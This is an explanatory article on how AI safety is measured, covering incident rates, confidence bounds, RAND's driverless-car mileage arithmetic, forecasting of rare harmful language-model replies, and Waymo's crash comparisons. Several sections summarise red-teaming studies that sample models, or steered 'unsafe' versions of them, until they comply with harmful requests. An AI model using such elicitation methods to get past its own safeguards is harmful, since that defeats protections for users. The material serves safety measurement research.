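# How safety progress is measured and evidenced across AI application domains

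## What counts as evidence that an AI system has become safer

Measuring the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) systems means finding out how often they cause harm, how bad the harm is, and whether either is changing. Regulators need this information to decide whether driverless taxis may carry passengers, and hospitals need it when they buy software that looks for tumours in scans. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish test results with new models partly to show that these behave better than the old ones. The kind and quality of evidence differ greatly between these fields.

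A system has become safer if the rate or severity of harm has fallen for the same use. The use has to be the same because a change in use can reduce harm without making the system itself any safer. A hospital could cut the errors of its scan-reading software to zero by switching it off, and a company could lower its chatbot's failure rate by attracting users who only want recipes.

### Incidents, exposure and severity

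An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Some definitions include only events that caused actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses this narrower definition and classes near misses as "hazards". If near misses and injuries are recorded separately, the wider definition is more useful for measurement, because near misses are usually more common.

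*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven, patients screened or replies given. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure.

An invented example shows why the division is necessary. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis drives 1 million miles in its first year and has 10 crashes, then drives 4 million miles the next year and has 20. The number of crashes has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 10 per million miles to 5. Mengesha and colleagues point out that total harm can be large and growing even while harm per use falls, and the city has more injured people to treat in the second year. Whether it is worse off overall depends on what the taxis replaced. If human drivers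 would have had 8 crashes per million miles on the same trips, they would have had 32 crashes that year instead of the taxis' 20.

American roads show the same effect on a larger scale. Road deaths fell about 12%, from 44,525 in 1976 to 39,345 in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues from the robotaxi company Waymo. Deaths per 100 million miles fell much further, from 3.35 to 1.20, because Americans now drive more than twice as far.

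Records add a complication, because some events never reach them. This is *underreporting*, and it means that the number of incidents on record depends on three quantities at once:

recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents that someone records

If the share of incidents that is recorded rises from 20% to 40%, perhaps because newspapers have taken an interest, the incident count doubles even though the system and its use haven't changed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that public incident databases generally lack data on both exposure (how much a system is used) and the share of incidents recorded, so they cannot measure risk by themselves.

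*Severity* is how bad the harm is. Perset and Aranda grade it from an incident, to a serious incident (such as a death), to a disaster that disrupts the functioning of a whole community. Measuring severity separately from the rate reveals changes that a simple count would miss. If a fleet has 100 crashes in each of two years over the same mileage, but serious injuries fall from 10 to 4, the fleet has become safer even though its crash rate has not changed.

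*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of fifteen recommendations for studies of driverless-car crashes, advises caution in using mild harm to judge severe harm, even though cases of mild harm accumulate faster. Minor crashes do not necessarily have the same causes as severe ones, so a fall in minor crashes may be a poor guide to deaths.

### What a safety claim has to specify

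The claim "our car is now safer" can be checked only if the person making it specifies which harm has fallen, over how much exposure, compared with what, and under which conditions. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) gives examples in this form. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, developed the framework after Uber's driverless-car group asked for help. In one example, the harm is death within 30 days of a crash, and the exposure is miles driven on public roads. The comparison is with human drivers in urban areas between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. in normal weather. The conditions are streets and parking lots in urban Dallas, away from highways, in daylight and dry weather. If the developer adds night driving, the old figures are no longer enough to establish whether the car is safer.

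Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that evaluators should first decide on the claim and then ask what data could support it. In practice, people often start with whatever logs or official reports exist. A log that engineers keep to catch faults may be accurate but still useless for ranking two systems.

Much of the difficulty in comparing safety over time comes from changing conditions, because a different mix of tasks can look like a change in safety. In the invented figures below, a fleet moves most of its driving from city streets, where crashes are common, to motorways, where they are rarer.

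| | City streets | Motorways | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 160 crashes in 8 million miles (20 per million) | 10 crashes in 2 million miles (5 per million) | 170 crashes in 10 million miles (17 per million) |
| Year 2 | 48 crashes in 2 million miles (24 per million) | 48 crashes in 8 million miles (6 per million) | 96 crashes in 10 million miles (9.6 per million) |

The overall rate falls by 44%, yet the cars have become 20% more likely to crash per mile on both kinds of road. The overall rate is an average of the rates on each road type, weighted by that type's share of the miles. It fell because a much larger share of the miles was driven on motorways, where crashes are rarer. An analyst can correct for this shift by applying the second year's rates to the first year's mix of roads. That gives 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 6 = 20.4 crashes per million miles, against 17 the year before. The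 correction is only possible if someone recorded which miles were driven on each type of road.

The choice of comparison depends on the decision. Comparing a system with its earlier version shows whether it has improved, but a greatly improved system can still do worse than a person. To find out whether handing the task over to the system would reduce harm, evaluators need to compare it with people.

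The *human baseline* is the rate at which people doing the same task under similar conditions cause or suffer the harm. Waymo's researchers call this rate a "benchmark", which can be confusing because in language model research, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

Choosing which human drivers to compare against is also difficult. The average car on American roads in 2016 was about 12 years old, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn that a comparison between such cars and new driverless ones is biased. New cars protect their occupants better than old ones, whether a person or a computer is driving.

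Who calculates the results also matters. The company that runs a system usually has the best records of exposure, but it has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for openness about definitions and methods, and for independent researchers to repeat the work where they can. They do not conclude that outsiders should ignore company studies, since many comparisons would be impossible without company data.

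### Outcomes, precursors and processes

Counting harm directly is often slow, so people also use indirect evidence. The RAND framework divides measures of car safety into three groups, which also apply to other fields. *Outcome measures* count the harm itself. *Precursor measures* count events that tend to come before harm. *Process measures* record what an organisation does to prevent harm. RAND calls outcome measures "lagging" and precursor measures "leading".

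| | Driverless cars | Medical AI | Language models | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Injuries | Missed cancers | A user hurt after following bad advice | None needed, as this is the harm |
| Precursor | Near misses, traffic violations | Errors on stored scans | Dangerous answers in a test | Fewer precursors must go with less harm |
| Process | An audit of safety procedures | A review of how the maker chose its training data | A published safety policy | The procedure must change the system, and the change must reduce harm |

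Outcome measures are the easiest to justify as evidence of safety, but the cause of an outcome can still be disputed because a patient may die for reasons unrelated to the software. Their main drawback is that serious outcomes are rare and take time to appear.

Precursors can be observed sooner and in greater numbers than the harm they are meant to predict, but they are useful only if they do predict it. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want that link to hold across circumstances, so that a measure predicts crashes as well at low speed as at high speed. They are wary of one popular precursor, the disengagement, in which a test car leaves automated mode because the technology has failed or the safety driver has stepped in. Fewer disengagements may mean that the software has improved or that the company has trained its drivers to step in less, which it has a reason to do if the public judges it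 by this number.

A language model's test failures are also precursors, and how well they predict what happens in real use depends on how closely the test resembles it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves afterwards.

Process measures are the least direct evidence about harm. An audit can establish that a company follows its own rules, but showing that those rules prevent injuries requires evidence from outcomes or well-founded precursors. However, process measures are available before anyone is at risk.

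Some outcomes and precursors come from *field data*, which are measurements taken from a system in ordinary use rather than in a test. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) compare AI systems to medicines. Drug companies test a drug in stages before it goes on sale, but some side effects only appear once many different people take it, including people whose doctors prescribe it for something else. Doctors and manufacturers therefore keep reporting harm after approval. AI systems have the same problem, especially when their makers do not know in advance how people will use them.

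### From one task to countless tasks

A driverless car has one task, which is to carry people or goods from one place to another without hitting anything. Its main harms are familiar, its miles can be counted, and there are millions of human drivers to compare it with. This understanding of car safety took a long time to develop. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the car industry first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects the people inside it, and European regulators later extended that protection to pedestrians and cyclists. Researchers who study driverless cars today can start with a working list of harms and a unit of exposure, miles driven.

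A language model is an *open-ended system*, meaning that nobody can list its tasks, users and possible harms in advance. The same person may ask it for a poem, a tax calculation and advice about chest pain within an hour. The model can also give different answers to the same question, and some harms, such as an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, may develop only over months. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), there is less agreement on what an AI evaluation should measure than on clinical endpoints (the results that medical trials are designed to measure) or airworthiness standards.

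Weidinger and colleagues separate misinformation into three parts: whether a statement is true, whether people believe it, and how far it spreads. Researchers can check truth from the model's output alone, but they have to study users to measure belief and the wider systems that carry the statement to measure spread. A model might become more accurate but also more persuasive when it is wrong, and there is no agreed way to weigh one change against the other.

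The unit of exposure is just as unsettled. Scanlon and colleagues, in the Waymo paper, borrow the insurance rule that a good unit rises in proportion to expected loss and is cheap to obtain and verify. Miles driven meet that standard fairly well once analysts allow for the type of road. For AI in general, the usage index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI, combines active users, tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and customer spending, all of which have gaps and biases.

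Whether an AI system appears to have become safer can depend on whether harm is measured per user or per conversation. Suppose a million people each have ten conversations with a chatbot one year and forty the next, and harmful replies rise from 100 to 200. The rate of harmful replies per user has doubled, but the rate per conversation has halved. A parent worried about a child might reasonably use the per-user rate, while an engineer comparing two versions of the model might reasonably use the per-conversation rate.

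Language models also have users who deliberately try to get harmful output from them. Other road users rarely try to cause a crash, so a car's past miles are a reasonable guide to its future ones. But a language model's users may find a trick and share it, and the failure rate can then jump even though the model hasn't changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with deliberate misuse, because it assumes that risk builds up passively through recorded use, while attackers don't declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported.

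Medical AI lies between the two. Software that looks for breast cancer in mammograms has a narrow task and a known harm, which is missing a cancer. Researchers can count the patients it screens, compare it with radiologists who do the same work, and randomly assign patients to care with or without it. But the software often acts through a doctor, who may overrule it or trust it too much, and a missed cancer may take years to show. In hospitals where AI runs in the background, even the unit of exposure is unclear. Santoro (2026) notes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that one could count outputs, decisions or patient visits. When a doctor or patient asks a general chatbot for medical advice, most of the difficulties of open-ended systems return.

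### The kinds of evidence

Statistical theory can show how much exposure is needed before a low count of rare harms is meaningful evidence of safety. Crash rates for driverless cars measure outcomes over a known amount of driving and can be compared with rates for human drivers. Clinical trials compare care with and without an AI system, and later follow-up shows whether the results hold in routine practice. Benchmarks put the same questions to every language model, so scores are easy to compare, but separate evidence is needed to link them to real harm. In stress tests, expert attackers or automated programs search for failures that ordinary questions would miss. Researchers can also sample real chatbot conversations and estimate failure rates from a known number of conversations or replies. Incident reports and investigations reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but they usually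 lack the exposure data needed to calculate a rate. A safety case uses such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which outside reviewers can examine before release.

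## How much experience it takes to show that harm is rare

Driving 1,000 miles without hurting anyone is very little evidence that a driverless car is safe, because almost any human driver could do the same. A clean record rules out high rates of harm but not low ones, and a longer clean record rules out lower rates. Statisticians can calculate how long a record must be to support a particular claim.

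### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of causing harm in every trial, and one trial does not affect another. A trial might be a mile driven or a reply given. Each trial passes without harm with probability 1 − p, so n trials in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains possible satisfies

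(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. Software that has examined 300 scans containing tumours and missed none could still be missing 1% of tumours. The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence, and it becomes 4.6 at 99% and 0.7 at 50%.

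The 95% in the rule describes the method, which gives a bound above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated uses. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

### When the count is not zero

Most records contain a few events. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the number of events in a fixed amount of exposure follows a *Poisson distribution*. Let μ be the expected number of events, which is the rate multiplied by the exposure. The probability of seeing exactly x events is

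P(x) = e^(−μ) × μ^x / x!

For x = 0 this is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3, so the rule of three is a special case.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The exact Poisson interval for μ runs from the value at which a count of x or more would have a probability of 2.5% to the value at which a count of x or fewer would have that same probability. Dividing both ends by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. Many analysts use a simpler formula, the normal approximation x ± 1.96√x, which works well only for large counts.

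| Events seen | Exact 95% interval for the expected number | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 80 to 120 |

The upper end for zero events is 3.7 here, not 3, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end. The intervals for small counts are very wide, so if a fleet has three serious crashes one year and one the next over the same mileage, the drop could easily be luck.

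### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this kind of arithmetic to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

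Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, with no deaths. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate as high as 230 per 100 million miles, about 200 times the human rate.

Even a fleet with half the human death rate could fail the 275-million-mile test. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of completing it without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles under the exact Poisson bound.

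Showing that the cars are better than people takes far more driving. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the cars' true rate, the RAND formula for the number of miles is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

In the formula, 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the miles needed. Cars with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to show it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Cars with 5% fewer deaths would have to drive 215 billion miles.

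More common kinds of harm need much less driving, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
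| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, at least for deaths and injuries. A large commercial fleet can drive enough to measure injury rates, and researchers have since compared the rates for Waymo's robotaxis with those for human drivers.

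The RAND figures are optimistic in one respect, because they treat the human rate as known exactly. Police records miss many minor crashes, and human driving changes from year to year. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all relied on the normal approximation. This makes little difference for a 20% improvement, where about 99 deaths would be expected during the study, but a great deal for large improvements. If the cars had 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, the RAND formula would give a requirement of only 70 million miles, yet even cars that never killed anyone would need 275 million.

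### A hundred thousand clean replies

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose a company tests a language model on 100,000 prompts and finds no harmful replies. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/100,000, or 0.003%. If the model then gives a billion replies to the public, the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 30,000 harmful ones. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion replies would take 3 billion test replies with no failures, and people or software would have to check them all.

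The calculation also assumes that the test replies are independent and resemble those in real use. Suppose the company used only 1,000 different prompts and collected 100 replies to each. If harm depends mainly on the prompt, the effective sample is closer to 1,000 than to 100,000, and as many as 0.3% of prompts could be dangerous. Using real prompts makes the test more like real use, but it doesn't make rare harms easier to detect. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) that OpenAI's tests on realistic conversations also lose resolution when failures are rare enough.

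### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

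They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate, and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of running another t hours without failure is one half when t equals t₀. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it would first need to be observed for a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take 114 years.

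An observer who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing, so much of the paper examines where that trust could come from. One source is the developer's record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer again started with no knowledge, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five attempts, this probability is 6/7, so the next product has a one-in-seven chance of missing its target. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are.

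Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units, less than a fourfold increase, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Mathematical proofs can rule out some faults, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

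In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their argument, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that much faster computers have made testing cheaper. Developers can now run very long tests in simulation, but then the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that judges the results is correct. They also corrected the common misreading that their first paper set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

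Chatbots build up exposure faster than aircraft do. A model that gives a billion replies a day produces a larger record in one day than any company could produce before release. But any harm in that record happened to real users, and the record is useful as evidence only if someone can tell which replies were harmful.

### What an update does to old evidence

These calculations all assume that the system stays the same while the evidence builds up. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Derek Jones, 2025), a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes Strigini, who describes the assumption behind RAND's argument as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Companies that make driverless cars and language models change their software often, so the assumption rarely holds for long.

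Even a bug fix can weaken the evidence, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix could do. They see no way to become confident in the new version except to run it for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, but the company has used eleven versions of the software for 25 million miles each. The latest version's record gives an upper bound of 12 deaths per 100 million miles, which is eleven times the human rate in the RAND report. To use the whole record, the company has to assume that no update made the cars more dangerous. Then the latest version is at least as safe as the average version, so an upper bound on the average also holds for the latest one. If the company assumes only that the latest version is at most twice as dangerous as any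 earlier one, the bound doubles.

The assumption is easier to defend when engineers change one small part and know how it interacts with the rest. Littlewood and Strigini warn that it can fail even then, because in some large programs with a long history of fixes, a further fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. The assumption is harder to defend for language models, because training a new version can change behaviour that the developers didn't mean to change. They can repeat their old tests on the new model, but 100,000 replies without a failure will again leave open a failure rate as high as 0.003%.

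### Extrapolating from near misses

Since waiting for harm takes so long, researchers also use precursors, such as near-collisions in traffic. Traffic engineers can film thousands of encounters at a busy junction and measure the gap in seconds between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of zero means a crash. The engineers fit a curve to the smallest gaps and extend it to zero to estimate how often crashes would happen, even if they filmed none.

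Near misses can be used to estimate crash rates only if crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. A driver who misjudges a gap will sometimes miss narrowly and sometimes crash, so narrow misses are informative. But a driver who falls asleep may crash without any near misses, and a curve fitted to alert drivers' encounters would not include that risk.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at Anthropic, applies the idea to language models. Its equivalent of the gap is a query's *elicitation probability*, p, the probability that the model's reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request might still comply once in 100,000 attempts. A single refusal looks the same whether p is one in a hundred or one in a trillion, but p shows how close the query came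 to working.

The method converts each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or very small values, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

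log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in n exceeds is the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, so the forecast is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose, for illustration, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when queries become ten times rarer. If the line stays straight, one query in 10,000 would exceed 10⁻², and one in 100,000 would exceed 10⁻¹. A company that saw no harmful replies in its test would then expect the worst of 100,000 real queries to produce a harmful reply about one time in ten.

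In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used an AI model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

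A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin of error for a safety decision, but it leaves much less uncertainty than having no estimate. The main experiments also made the task easier than it would be in practice. In most of them, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because this takes little compute, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled up to 500 replies to each query and searched for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

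Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and the experiments did not test this.

### Estimating rare replies with fewer samples

Forecasts like these need an elicitation probability for every query, and measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. By the rule of three, showing that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 for a single query takes about 30,000 replies, none of them harmful.

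Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five models that their makers had trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable reply, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% had produced at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference between the two models that the single-reply test did not show.

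Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often, then sample replies from this unsafe version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful reply x by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability that the original model gives that reply and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies sampled.

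Suppose harmful replies occur once in 10,000 attempts with the real model and once in ten with the unsafe version. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. If each harmful reply has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with 500 replies would most likely have found no harmful ones. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to match its results.

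The only check on the estimates was a set of 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion and depend entirely on the method. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings and uses an AI model to classify replies as harmful.

A low estimate for one query may not hold for a slightly different one. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of replying harmfully to one request about spreading hostility to foreigners. One rewording of the request raised the estimate to 28%.

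Other researchers have adapted methods from physics and engineering. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that writes children's stories. With 8 million generated texts, they could study stories with properties they estimate would occur once in a hundred trillion. They measured the stories' reading difficulty and probability, so the study tested the method and not the model's safety.

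Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. It estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a reply above a certain length, and one in ten of those produces a reply above a greater length, then one prompt in a hundred reaches the greater length. Multiplying the fractions from more steps gives the probability of extreme cases. Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long and costly replies. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, which do not represent what people type, so they present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

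### Failures that the test set misses

A forecast made by extending a line from the worst test results can be wrong even when the estimate for every test query is accurate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts into several parts.

One part of the error usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its actual rarity varies between test sets and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The method therefore tends to treat dangerous queries as more common than they are, and the line rises too steeply. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their forecasts were too low. Another part of the error depends on whether the true curve bends away from the straight line, and can make the forecast too high or too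 low.

The most dangerous forecasting error occurs when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that reliably gets past the model's safeguards. A test set of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no such query, but 100,000 real queries will contain about ten. If the test set contains none, a forecast extrapolated from it reflects only ordinary queries and can be far too low.

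Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method's forecasts of the worst case were also too low on real data, for all eleven models they tested. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. A better formula may not help, because scores on common queries may carry little information about rare ones.

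They instead propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where small models had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

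A model can fail predictably and still be unsafe. The main version of the training has a rule to block changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out this rule and also stopped reshuffling the training data, the squared forecast error on new passwords still fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

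## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million *rider-only miles*, with no human at the wheel. That is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's test for deaths, and more than enough to measure injury rates. On its Safety Impact website, Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how Waymo counted crashes and miles for its own cars and for human drivers.

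### How Waymo builds the comparison

Data on robotaxi crashes come from reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Its Standing General Order has required them since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including very minor ones. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported crashes changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Data on human drivers' crashes come from police records, which miss most such minor crashes. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which both sources record more reliably.

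Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi, because police data also exclude vehicles that were not touched. If a robotaxi swerves and two other cars collide, the crash does not count against Waymo, just as it would not count against a human driver who did the same.

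For the human baseline, Waymo takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its robotaxis use, which excludes freeways. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the mileage total includes both cars. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet as safe as human drivers would have a rate of 3.3, so comparing it with 1.9 would make it look over 70% more dangerous.

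Many minor injuries are never reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the human baseline would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below the baseline instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its cars.

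The last step adjusts for where in a city the cars drive. Waymo divides each city into small areas and calculates

baseline = sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose people do a fifth of their driving downtown, where they have 6 injury crashes per million miles, and the rest in the suburbs, where they have 2, for an average of 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the human baseline for the same mix of places is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A fleet with 2.8 crashes per million miles would match the citywide human average but have 42% fewer crashes than people driving in the same places. Waymo cannot also adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages, even though crash rates are higher late at night.

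The RAVE checklist, which researchers from Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) wrote with others, recommends making the driverless and human data as comparable as possible. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can reflect different reductions in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by 25%.

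### Results through June 2026

| | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

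The human crash rate used as a baseline varies much more between cities than Waymo's crash rate does. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest in San Francisco, mainly because people crash so often on the streets where Waymo drives there. An error in one city's baseline could therefore change that city's result greatly.

Waymo also estimates how many injury crashes of each type human drivers would have had over the same distance:

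| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideswipes and other lateral crashes | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
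| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

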